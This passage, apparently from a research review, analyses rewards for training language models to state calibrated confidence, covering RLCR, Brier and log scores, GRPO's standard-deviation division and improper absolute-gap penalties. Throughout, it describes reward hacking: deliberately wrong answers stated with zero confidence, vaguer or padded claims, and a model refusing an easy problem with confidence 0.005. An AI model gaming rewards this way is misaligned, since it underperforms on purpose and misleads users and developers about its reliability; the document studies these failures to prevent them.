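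The supervised stage alone made the model better calibrated but less informative outside mathematics. Compared with the original model, its calibration error fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61.

The opposite happened on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. A model trained with one of the other confidence rewards had a calibration error of only 0.02 because its reports clustered around its accuracy of 83%. Its AUROC was 0.59, and its Brier score of 0.133 was barely better than the 0.138 that a constant report would get. Adding the supervised stage raised AUROC to 0.76 but increased the calibration error to 0.14 and the Brier score to 0.165. The second model is probably easier to repair because developers can use labelled data to rescale its reports without changing their order, while no rescaling would make the first model better at distinguishing correct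 answers from incorrect ones.

### How much the results vary

Damani and colleagues used the same reward and found a much wider spread of confidence. On HotpotQA, their RLCR model reported confidence across the full range, often between 0.4 and 0.8, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with its confidence. Its confidence also depended on the solution, varying more across 16 separately written solutions to a question than across 16 analyses of the same solution.

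Two features of their set-up may have helped. They started from a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They also removed none, one or both of the key paragraphs from each training question, so the questions varied widely in difficulty. The following table compares six RLCR runs, two of them from *RL-ARC*, which used RLCR as a baseline.

| Starting model | Test questions | Source | Calibration error before and after | AUROC before and after |
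|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 0.53, 0.03 | 0.54, 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 0.79, 0.09 | 0.55, 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 0.34, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | *RL-ARC* | 0.54, 0.22 | 0.58, 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | *RL-ARC* | 0.42, 0.16 | 0.51, 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Wang and colleagues | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.72, 0.82 |

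Calibration error fell in every run, but the gain in AUROC ranged from 0 to 0.25. The three Qwen3-8B runs gained 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10, so the starting model does not determine how informative the reports become. The OLMo-2 run came closest to a constant report. Its accuracy was 61% and its Brier score was 0.24, the same as if it had reported 0.61 every time.

### Penalties that look reasonable but are improper

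Some rewards favour uninformative reports even when training works perfectly. The absolute gap, −|q − z|, looks like a simpler version of the Brier reward, but it equals the probability given to whatever happened, minus 1, so it has the same flaw as a score that pays that probability. Its average is

−p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = −p + (2p − 1)q,

which is a straight line in q. The line slopes upwards when p is above one half, so the best report is 1, and downwards when p is below one half, so the best report is 0. A reader of the best-scoring reports learns only whether each answer is more likely right than wrong.

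*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests penalising the absolute gap between the probability that a model gives to its chosen multiple-choice option and the label. The penalty is meant to prevent damage to calibration from training that rewards sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. When Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, its calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

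Sahoo justifies the penalty by pointing out, correctly, that the reward is highest when confidence exactly matches the label, but a model that is unsure of the label can't aim for an exact match. If its chosen option has a 60% chance of being right, it does best by raising the probability to 1, which is the overconfidence Sahoo wanted to prevent. Squaring the gap would fix this. Sahoo did not train a model with the penalty. Sahoo also suggests an upper limit on calibration error during training, but a constant report equal to the model's accuracy would satisfy that limit.

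The absolute gap is less harmful when labels are not simply right or wrong. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a longer answer, and compared the absolute gap with squared and logarithmic rewards. The absolute gap gave the worst calibration error (0.108, against 0.087 for the squared reward and 0.025 for the logarithmic reward), but the rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy was almost as high, at 0.54 against 0.55 and 0.57. This is probably because the grader also rated each sentence from 0 to 10. Under the absolute gap, the best report is the median of the ratings a sentence might receive, so a sentence that will probably be rated 8 should get a confidence of 8.

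An improper penalty can also bias confidence reports without removing their information. *RL-ARC* has the model report a second confidence, s, in its reasoning. To the RLCR reward it adds a penalty of (q − s)² for a correct answer and s² for a wrong one, each with an adjustable weight. If both weights are 1, the best report for the answer is p/(1 + p − p²), or 0.58 when p = 0.7. This is too low, but it still rises with p, so the reports keep their order and a developer can convert them back to p. The downward bias may also help a model that starts out overconfident, which could partly explain why the method had a lower calibration error than RLCR on mathematics (0.18 against 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B).

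### Choosing easier claims

In a longer answer, the model also chooses what to assert. In a paragraph about the Suez Canal, it could write that the canal opened in 1869, with confidence 0.7, or that it opened in the nineteenth century, with confidence 0.99. Under RLCR, these claims earn 0.49 and 0.98 on average if the model reports its confidence honestly. The best-effort condition does not discourage the vaguer claim, because vague claims are more likely to be right.

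How a reward combines claims also matters. If it averages them, an answer with one claim at p = 0.99 and another at p = 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.67 under RLCR, and leaving out the second claim raises this to 0.98. If it adds them up, leaving out a claim never raises the expected reward, but padding the answer does, since ten obvious facts at p = 0.99 add 9.8. Under the Brier penalty alone, making no claims gives the highest possible total.

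Leaving claims out can help the reader. In one sample from Zhang and colleagues, a model described stiff person syndrome, a rare disease, in six sentences. One wrongly blamed a lack of dopamine (confidence 4), and another wrongly called antibiotics a common treatment (confidence 2). Removing both would have improved the answer. But the reader loses out when the model omits something useful that it is 70% sure of, or replaces it with a truism.

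Their models could easily make this kind of selection, because the prompts asked for a paragraph about whatever the model knew of a subject and the reward was an average over sentences. The reward could even be higher for false claims. In their published code, a sentence can earn up to 31.6 points for confidence that matches its accuracy, but only 1.5 for being accurate. A plainly false sentence with a confidence of 0 therefore earns 31.6, while a sentence with a 70% chance of being fully accurate and a 30% chance of being wholly wrong earns about 28.6 on average with an honest confidence of 7.

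Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of reward hacking and found none. After GRPO training, answers averaged 131 words with a factual accuracy of 0.73, compared with 134 words and 0.72 for the original model. Measures of vocabulary and variety hardly changed, and an audit of 100 samples found no repetition loops or stock templates. These checks are good evidence against a collapse into short or false answers. They do not measure how many claims an answer makes or how specific those claims are, and answers of the same length could consist of precise dates or of generalities.

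A second test comes closer to isolating selection by having the trained model attach confidence to text that the original model had written, so the trained model could not choose the claims. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.57 in this test and 0.63 when the trained model wrote its own text. But a model with only supervised training, without a confidence reward, showed a similar difference (0.51 and 0.59), so the gap is weak evidence that the reward taught the model to pick easier claims.

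A grader that compares meanings instead of wordings would not remove the incentive to answer vaguely, because "in the nineteenth century" is still true. Developers could instead list in advance the facts that an answer should cover and add up the RLCR rewards only for those facts. A missing fact would add 0, and an honest attempt with probability p of being correct would add p² on average. Leaving a fact out would therefore never raise the expected reward, provided the grader rejected "the nineteenth century" where the list asks for a year.

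## How the training algorithm changes the reward

A model can become miscalibrated under a proper scoring rule without gaming it, because training algorithms change the reward before using it. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, and the confidence report that scores best after rescaling isn't always the one that scores best under the rule. A model trained on the rescaled rewards can therefore become overconfident and earn a lower average score under the rule. The optimiser causes this miscalibration. Gaming, through deliberately wrong answers, grader exploits or vague claims, can instead earn more than honest effort.

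Developers can tell the two problems apart by logging the original reward, which rises when a model learns to game it and falls when the training algorithm moves the model away from the reports that the scoring rule favours.

### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO gives each response an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. To compute it, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

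Suppose a model forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow and the true chance is 0.8. A group has two responses, one reporting 0.8 and the other 0.9.

| | Rain (80%) | No rain (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for reporting 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Brier reward for reporting 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.17 |
| Report of 0.9, after subtracting the mean | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
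| Report of 0.9, after also dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The honest report has the higher average reward. Subtracting the mean preserves that order, so the advantage of the 0.9 report is still slightly negative on average. Dividing by the standard deviation reverses the order, because the 0.9 report earns slightly more than the honest report when it rains and much less when it doesn't, but the division gives both differences the same weight. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

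Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change the direction of the expected update, whatever the group size. The mean includes each response's own reward, so a fraction 1/G of that reward cancels out, where G is the group size. The other rewards in the mean don't depend on what that response reported, so subtracting them makes no difference on average. The expected update is therefore 1 − 1/G times what it would be without the subtraction, or 31/32 in a group of 32.

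Dividing by the standard deviation is different because its value depends on the outcome. In the example, it is 0.015 when it rains and 0.085 when it doesn't. Overconfident forecasts of rain lose reward on dry days, and the division shrinks those days' rewards relative to those on rainy days.

The division does less harm when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups then maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, where p is the model's probability of answering a question correctly. Both quantities rise with p, so training still favours right answers. Only the weight of each question changes, with more going to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05.

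### The shifted target

Ye and colleagues also derive what the division does to a proper score. Let outcome k have true probability pₖ, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's various reports would receive if k happened. GRPO adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In large groups, the update then favours the report that would be honest if the probability of outcome k were

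p̃ₖ = [pₖ/(σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [pⱼ/(σⱼ + ε)].

The formula assumes that the evidence is fixed and that one outcome determines every score in the group. The target equals the true probabilities only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome.

In the rain example, suppose the reports cluster near 0.8 with a small spread s. If it rains, the Brier reward is −(1 − q)², which has a slope of 0.4 at q = 0.8, so the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.4s. If it doesn't rain, the reward is −q², the slope is −1.6 and the standard deviation is about 1.6s. Ignoring ε, the weights are 0.8/0.4 = 2 for rain and 0.2/1.6 = 0.125 for no rain, and the target for rain is

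2/(2 + 0.125) = 0.94.

Once training has moved the reports to 0.94, the standard deviations are about 0.12s when it rains and 1.88s when it doesn't. The target is then about 0.985, and once the reports reach that, it becomes 0.996. Each step multiplies the target's odds by four because the true probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of four to one. The target therefore keeps moving towards 1. If an event's probability is below one half, the target moves towards 0 in the same way. The log score gives the same sequence because its two standard deviations have the same ratio as those of the Brier score.

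When reports lie close together, raising one by their standard deviation adds about 1 to its advantage if the event happens and subtracts about 1 if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in effect replaces the Brier reward with −|q − z|, where q is the report and z is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Reporting 0 or 1 maximizes the expected value of that reward.

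Ye and colleagues caution that the distortion does not always cause overconfidence. If the reports for an event with a chance of 0.8 cluster near 0.1, for example, the formula gives a target of 0.31. This target would raise the reports, but it is still much too low. If the reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are equal and there is no distortion.

With more than two outcomes, probability can also move from one outcome to another. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the standard deviations of their scores are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 2. The target probabilities are then 0.29, 0.53 and 0.18, so the second outcome has the highest target instead of the first. Ye and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation cannot flatten the target if the more likely outcomes have the smaller standard deviations.

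### Training with and without the division

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compared GRPO with three algorithms that do not divide by the group's standard deviation: PPO, RLOO, and a version of GRPO without that step. PPO trains a second model to estimate the expected reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. All the runs used the log reward.

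Their simplest test had 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, it used a table of how often to report each of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. In the other test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. The outcomes came from real experiments on human cells, and the model was evaluated on suppressed genes that had not been used in its training.

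| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, the model trained with ordinary GRPO ended up reporting 0.99 for every category where "yes" was the more common answer and 0.01 for every other category. The shifted target pushes reports to these extremes, which also explains the size of the error. Categories with rates spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below a report of 0.99. AUROC fell because the model gave the same report for all categories on the same side of 0.5. Accuracy hardly differed between the algorithms, at about 75% on the artificial data and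 67% to 68% on the gene experiments, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a report falls.

Bereket and Leskovec also tested whether clipping harms calibration. GRPO and PPO usually use clipping to limit how far one batch of responses can move the model. Very tight clipping made almost no difference to calibration on the artificial data, and the gene models trained without the division were well calibrated despite clipping.

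In the gene experiments, the reward on validation questions began to fall early in the ordinary GRPO run, whereas gaming would have made it rise. Bereket and Leskovec still evaluated that model at the same late stage as the others to see where its predictions would settle. A developer who stopped training when the validation reward peaked would probably have seen a smaller calibration error.

They did not train a model with the Brier score, but they calculated the advantages it would produce and found the same bias towards overconfident reports. They suspect that other strictly proper rules also produce this bias, and leave a formal treatment to later work.

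Ye and colleagues tested both scores in October 2026 on their news-searching forecaster, which they built on GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it with each score, with and without the division, and kept everything else the same. Each version then made 3,188 forecasts.

| Training reward | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Unusable forecasts |
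|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The division worsened both scores under both rewards. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 on the same benchmark, so training with the division made it worse at forecasting. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771.

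Unusable forecasts received the worst possible score, and they account for roughly half of the difference in Brier score between the two models trained on the Brier reward. They distort the comparison between the two models trained on the log reward less, because both produced about the same small number of them. When Ye and colleagues compared only cases where both versions gave usable forecasts, the differences in both scores were still statistically significant.

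The two versions picked the right outcome about equally often, with no significant difference under either reward. The damage was mainly to calibration rather than discrimination, and in these runs it took the form of overconfidence. The statistical tests account for variation between events but not between repeated training runs.

### When the division hides the size of a penalty

The division can also remove information that developers deliberately put into the reward. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded a target t stated in the prompt. They used the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues suggested, which deducts 1 point for a wrong answer at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

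If a group has six right answers, two wrong ones and no abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, whatever the penalty. With only two different rewards in the group, the advantages depend only on how many responses earned each. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups with all three kinds of response, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

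An earlier method that kept the division produced a model that didn't adjust to the target. Its developers blamed the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once, and other researchers suggested that a single model lacked the capacity to do this. He and colleagues removed the division and also scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This rules out a basic lack of capacity, but because they made two changes, the comparison with the earlier method doesn't show how much removing the division contributed.

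*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* measured a similar shift under a reward with a bonus for diverse answers. In groups of four, the division moved the predicted point at which training settles from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695. In groups of eight, the predicted shift was smaller, from 0.792 to 0.713, so its size is hard to guess without a calculation.

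### Confidence in the model's own answers

Bereket and Leskovec, and Ye and colleagues, studied forecasts of outside events, where one outcome decides every score in the group. When a model reports confidence in its own answers, some responses in a group may be right and others wrong, so the formula for the shifted target doesn't apply directly, but the same algebra still shows where the division would distort RLCR.

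Suppose the reports in a group average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows how much a 0.05 increase in a response's report changes its advantage after the division.

| Answers in the group | Standard deviation of RLCR rewards | Change for a right answer | Change for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 0.03 | +1 | – |
| Half right, half wrong | 0.70 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
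| All wrong | 0.07 | – | −1 |

In the mixed group, most of the variation in reward comes from correctness, so dividing by that variation leaves little signal about confidence. In the other groups, only confidence varies, and the division magnifies small differences between reports. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong therefore influence its confidence much more than questions with mixed results. If the model can't tell which of these questions it gets right, and it gets most of them right, the division pushes its confidence towards 1, as in the rain example.

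Small groups make this worse. If each answer to a question has a 90% chance of being correct, 43% of groups of eight contain only correct answers, and almost none contain only wrong ones. The all-correct groups raise confidence much more strongly than the mixed groups can lower it. Only 3% of groups of 32 are all correct.

Some developers skip groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. This removes the groups that the division magnifies most but introduces a different bias. The same question then counts only when at least one of its eight answers is wrong, and in those groups 82% of answers are right. A model that gives one confidence for the question would learn to report about 0.82 instead of 0.9, even without the division.

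### Which studies kept the division

Turtel and colleagues omitted the division by the standard deviation when they trained their forecasting model, and Damani and colleagues followed their example for RLCR. Wang and colleagues kept it, as did Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Confidence Before Answering* and Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The last two papers reward the answer and the confidence separately and divide each reward by its own standard deviation.

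| Study | What the model states | Division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Probability of an outside event | Removed |
| Ye and colleagues | Probabilities of outside events | Removed, except in the comparison runs |
| He and colleagues | An answer or an abstention | Removed |
| Damani and colleagues | Confidence after answering | Removed |
| Wang and colleagues | Confidence after answering | Kept |
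| Li and colleagues | Confidence before answering | Kept, separately for each reward |
| Ma and colleagues | Confidence after answering | Kept, separately for each reward |

Li and colleagues kept the division and still cut the calibration error of a small Qwen model on mathematics from 0.54 to 0.09. They penalise the squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of the group's answers that were right. Dividing shifts the confidence that scores best from the average of that share towards its median. The two are usually close for a single question, but they can be far apart across questions that look alike to the model. If it gets 90% of its answers right on six of ten such questions and 10% on the other four, the average is 0.58 and the median is 0.9.

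Dividing by the standard deviation matters less for Ma and colleagues because their confidence reward already uses the absolute gap between the stated confidence and its target. The reward's slope has the same size on both sides of the target, so the standard deviation stays about the same when the target changes.

The normalisation makes comparisons with RLCR harder to interpret, because two models trained with "the RLCR reward" may have received different signals. Ma and colleagues found that their RLCR model's confidence collapsed towards extreme values, whereas Damani and colleagues trained without the division and their model used the whole range. Ma and colleagues define GRPO with the division and describe RLCR only as adding a Brier loss to the reward, so their RLCR run may have kept the division. That would help explain the extreme values, but the two runs also differed in starting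 model, training questions and group size (8 against 32).

Wang and colleagues attribute RLCR's weaknesses to limited exploration of confidence values, while Ma and colleagues attribute them to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. Either explanation may be right, but the division could also contribute to both results. Training each reward with and without the division, on the same model and questions, would show how much it contributes.

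### A reward that reproduces the Brier gradient

In one simple case, the algorithm and the scoring rule agree exactly, although the reward looks improper. Suppose a model chooses from a list of options by assigning each option a probability qₐ and then sampling one. Let zₐ be 1 if option a is right and 0 otherwise, and let the reward for choosing it be zₐ − qₐ. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, show that the expected update is

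Σₐ qₐ(zₐ − qₐ)∇ln qₐ = Σₐ (zₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ = −½∇Σₐ (qₐ − zₐ)²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first step works because ∇ln qₐ equals ∇qₐ/qₐ, so the probability of sampling the option cancels out. The result is half the gradient of the negative Brier score. Antunes and colleagues credit the observation to the developer of eve-rlcd, an open model for this kind of decision.

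Suppose the first of two options is right 80% of the time and the model chooses it with probability 0.6. Choosing it earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and choosing the other earns 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so training makes the first option more likely. At a probability of 0.8, both averages are 0 and training no longer favors either option. If the reward were instead 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, the averages would stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and training would raise the probability to 1.

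The identity depends on qₐ being the probability with which the model samples the option. If the model instead wrote its confidence as text and earned z − q, it would do best by always writing 0. The identity therefore doesn't yield a simpler reward for written confidence reports.

Subtracting the group mean preserves the agreement. *SanSi* (2026) derives the same half-Brier gradient, multiplied by (G − 1)/G. It also compares this kind of reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training over three runs each. Accuracy was similar, at about 72%, and calibration error was lower with reinforcement learning in each pair of runs (0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 with supervised training).

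Dividing by the standard deviation would break the agreement. With two options, a group contains at most two different rewards, and the right option always gets the higher one. According to He and colleagues' calculation, the advantages then depend only on how many responses gave each option. They are the same as under a right-or-wrong reward, so the model would again learn to put all its probability on the more likely option.

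## Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately

A reward that meets the best-effort condition removes the incentive to fail on purpose. Developers can also keep the reward as it is and change which parts of the response it trains. A model writes its response in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training algorithm can apply a reward to only some of them.

Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and V(a) the average confidence reward it earns after giving that answer. The overall average is J = Σₐ π(a)V(a), and its gradient has two parts:

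∇J = Σₐ V(a)∇π(a) + Σₐ π(a)∇V(a).

The first part makes answers with a high V more probable. Under the Brier reward, an honest attempt with p = 0.3 has V = −0.21, while "banana" with a confidence of 0 has V = 0, so this part makes "banana" more probable. The second part improves the confidence report for whatever answer the model gave. Separate training keeps the second part and drops the first.

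### Training only the confidence

The simplest way to reward confidence separately from the answer is to generate the answer before confidence training begins. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions from TriviaQA, then treated each answer as part of the input. The model added a confidence from 0 to 10, and training rewarded only that number.

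They used the log reward, which is dangerous when developers combine it with a reward for correctness. Damani and colleagues tried that combination on an artificial task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and predicted the next one. The instructions allowed the model to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. It learned to do so almost every time, and its accuracy was 0, compared with 34.4% under RLCR. On HotpotQA the same reward did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%, although giving up would have earned more on every question where the model's chance of being correct was below 0.648. When the answer is already fixed, the log reward can't encourage the model to answer wrongly on either task.

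Bani-Harouni and colleagues clipped the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the reward finite. Their text describes the clipping correctly, but their printed formula for wrong answers takes the smaller of 1 − q and 0.999, which would still give minus infinity at full confidence. The rule stays proper, though with only eleven levels the best report isn't always the nearest one. Reporting 10 beats reporting 9 only when p is above 0.978, so a model with p = 0.96 does best by reporting 9. Under the Brier score, the threshold would be 0.95.

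For Llama-3-8B, calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Results for four other models were similar but less uniform. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 66.9% to 68.3% for Gemma-2-9B, and changed by less than half a percentage point for two Qwen models, whose calibration errors remained at 0.13 and 0.15.

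Supervised training can also adjust the confidence without training the answer. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) minimised the average Brier penalty over the 101 confidence values from 0 to 100, weighting each value by the model's probability of reporting it. This removes the noise of sampling one value at a time, but it doesn't help with values that the model rarely reports, because the slope for each value is still its probability times its advantage, as in the calculation by Wang and colleagues. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

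Damani and colleagues tested the same idea on longer responses. They applied the Brier reward to a model they had already trained for correctness, but only to the parts of the response where it analyzed its answer and stated its confidence. Applying this reward to the whole response had reduced accuracy to zero. With the reasoning and answer masked, accuracy was 62.0%, nearly identical to RLCR's.

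But the confidence reports were much less informative than RLCR's. Their calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and their AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69. Their Brier score was 0.24, no better than if the model had reported 0.62 every time.

Damani and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training for correctness may have left the model with too little variety in its outputs to be a good starting point, or the rewards for accuracy and calibration may reinforce each other when a model learns both together. The comparison can't separate these reasons, because the RLCR model started from the base model and also learned both together. In *Rewarding Doubt*, training only the confidence produced informative reports, with an AUROC of 0.86. This makes the starting point the more likely reason, although the questions also differed.

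### Stating the confidence before the answer

*Confidence Before Answering*, by Li and colleagues, presents CoCA, a method in which the model states its confidence before it answers, using about 10 tokens. An RLCR model, which reports confidence after answering, needed about 840 tokens to reach its report on mathematics. With CoCA, a system could therefore send a hard question to a stronger model before the first model starts its answer.

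Stating confidence before answering gives the model a new way to game the reward: it can state a low confidence and then make it accurate by failing. Suppose that the opening "0.6" usually leads to an honest attempt with p = 0.6, and the opening "0" usually leads to a refusal. If each confidence is scored against the correctness of the answer that follows it, the average reward is −0.24 for the first opening and close to 0 for the second. Training would favour the second opening even if the confidence reward were never applied to the answer's tokens, because the answer depends on what the model has already written.

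CoCA has two defences. It trains the answer tokens for correctness at the same time, so the model learns to answer correctly after any opening. It also compares each confidence with the whole group's success rate instead of the response's own label. In a group of 16, one deliberate failure lowers that rate by at most 1/16, far too little to make a report of 0 accurate on a question the model usually gets right.

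Li and colleagues also trained the model in two passes over the data, the first for correctness and the second for confidence alone. In the second pass, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When asked to evaluate a simple expression given that tan α = 2, the model reported a confidence of 0.005 and declined to answer because "the instruction is unclear". Li and colleagues call this reward hacking.

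They don't specify which tokens the second pass updated. If the confidence reward applied to the whole response, it could reinforce refusals directly. If it applied only to the opening, refusals could still have spread because the answer follows the opening. A model trained for correctness is usually overconfident, so openings that state unusually low confidence would score well at first. If refusals tend to follow such openings, the success rate falls, which makes low confidence even more accurate. In either case, the group target alone did not prevent the collapse.

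A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, using both rewards throughout. It compared applying each reward to its own segment of the response with applying both to the whole response.

| Test questions | Accuracy, separate and joint | Calibration error, separate and joint | AUROC, separate and joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.9%, 52.8% | 0.12, 0.09 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Code | 77.5%, 77.4% | 0.15, 0.23 | 0.74, 0.52 |
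| Factual questions | 29.0%, 29.2% | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.70, 0.69 |

The joint reward did not reduce accuracy. The model trained on it did better in mathematics, but most of its lead comes from the 2025 AIME, where it solved four of 30 problems and the model trained with separate rewards solved one. That difference is too small to mean much. Separating the rewards helped most clearly on code, which neither model had trained on, where it improved the confidence reports but not the answers.

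Asking for confidence first can make answers worse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only for correctness solved 57.2% of the coding problems when it just answered them, but 39.0% when it also had to state its confidence. CoCA reached 46.7%, recovering less than half of that loss.

### Group averages as targets

A single label is a noisy target. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the label is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.24. The average of eight labels has the same mean but a variance of only 0.03. Averaging therefore gives training a steadier signal, and under the Brier reward it barely changes the best report for a model that can't tell its attempts apart.

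The drawback is that the model gains nothing by identifying which of its attempts failed. Suppose it can identify them perfectly. It could report 1 for right attempts and 0 for wrong ones, or it could report 0.6 every time. The group is large, so its success rate is close to 0.6.

| Reports | Average Brier reward, own label as target | Average Brier reward, group average as target |
|---|---|---|
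| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0.6 every time | −0.24 | 0 |

When the target is the group average, the model scores best if its reported confidence ignores any evidence about whether the particular answer is correct. This is reasonable in CoCA, where the model reports its confidence before answering and the number describes its chance of getting the question right. But it is a serious flaw when the user wants to know whether to trust the specific answer they received.

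Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), trains the reasoning and answer for correctness. It trains the confidence that follows to be close to a target halfway between the group average and the response's own label. On five sets of mathematics problems, this target gave a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.138 for own labels alone and 0.209 for group averages alone.

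AUROC doesn't clearly show the expected weakness of group averages. On AIME 2025, AUROC was 0.84 with group averages alone, 0.72 with own labels alone and 0.95 with the mixture. These figures pool attempts at different questions, so a model can score well by telling hard questions from easy ones, which group averages reward. Comparing the confidence of right and wrong attempts at the same question would be a better test.

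DCPO's confidence reward is also improper, because it uses the absolute gap instead of the squared gap. If p = 0.6, the mixed target is 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one. If the model can't distinguish right attempts from wrong ones, its expected reward is highest when it reports the more common target, 0.8. If p = 0.4, the targets are 0.7 and 0.2, and the best report is 0.2. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives honest confidence under a strictly proper rule, but the proof doesn't cover the reward they used. Squaring the gap would make p the best report.

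### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues separate the rewards because they believe that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Their proof makes two assumptions, that the model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy and that its right answers tend to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. Making right answers more probable then raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. In their formula, the inner product of the two gradients is

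−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(z, φ),

where ℓ is the calibration penalty, c the average confidence, z the label and φ the confidence attached to a response. Both factors after the minus sign are positive, so the product is negative.

The proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but the first gradient improves that accuracy. Suppose half the model's responses are right with a confidence of 0.9 and half are wrong with a confidence of 0.7. Accuracy is 0.5 and average confidence is 0.8, a gap of 0.3. If training raises the share of right responses to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.82, but the gap shrinks to 0.22. In general, accuracy rises by the share of responses that change from wrong to right, and average confidence rises by that share times the difference in confidence between right and wrong responses, which can't exceed 1. The gap therefore can't widen, and the conflict disappears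 when accuracy is allowed to change. In the experiments, training for correctness alone cut calibration error from 0.435 to 0.372 as accuracy improved.

The rewards for correctness and calibration conflict when confidence q is below one half, because the Brier term alone then scores a wrong answer higher than a right one with the same confidence. In RLCR, the point for correctness outweighs this, but the right answer scores only 2q more than the wrong one, so a model may learn less from its rare successes on hard questions.

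With Qwen3-8B, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 56.5% for RLCR. Their calibration errors were close, at 0.128 for DCPO and 0.139 for RLCR. Ma and colleagues highlight a fall from 0.435 to 0.128, but 0.435 is the untrained model's error, and RLCR achieved most of the same reduction.

The table below compares accuracy across studies. The figures for separate rewards come from Damani and colleagues' masked-loss run, DCPO and CoCA.

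| Model and test questions | Source | Correctness-only | Combined (RLCR) | Separate |
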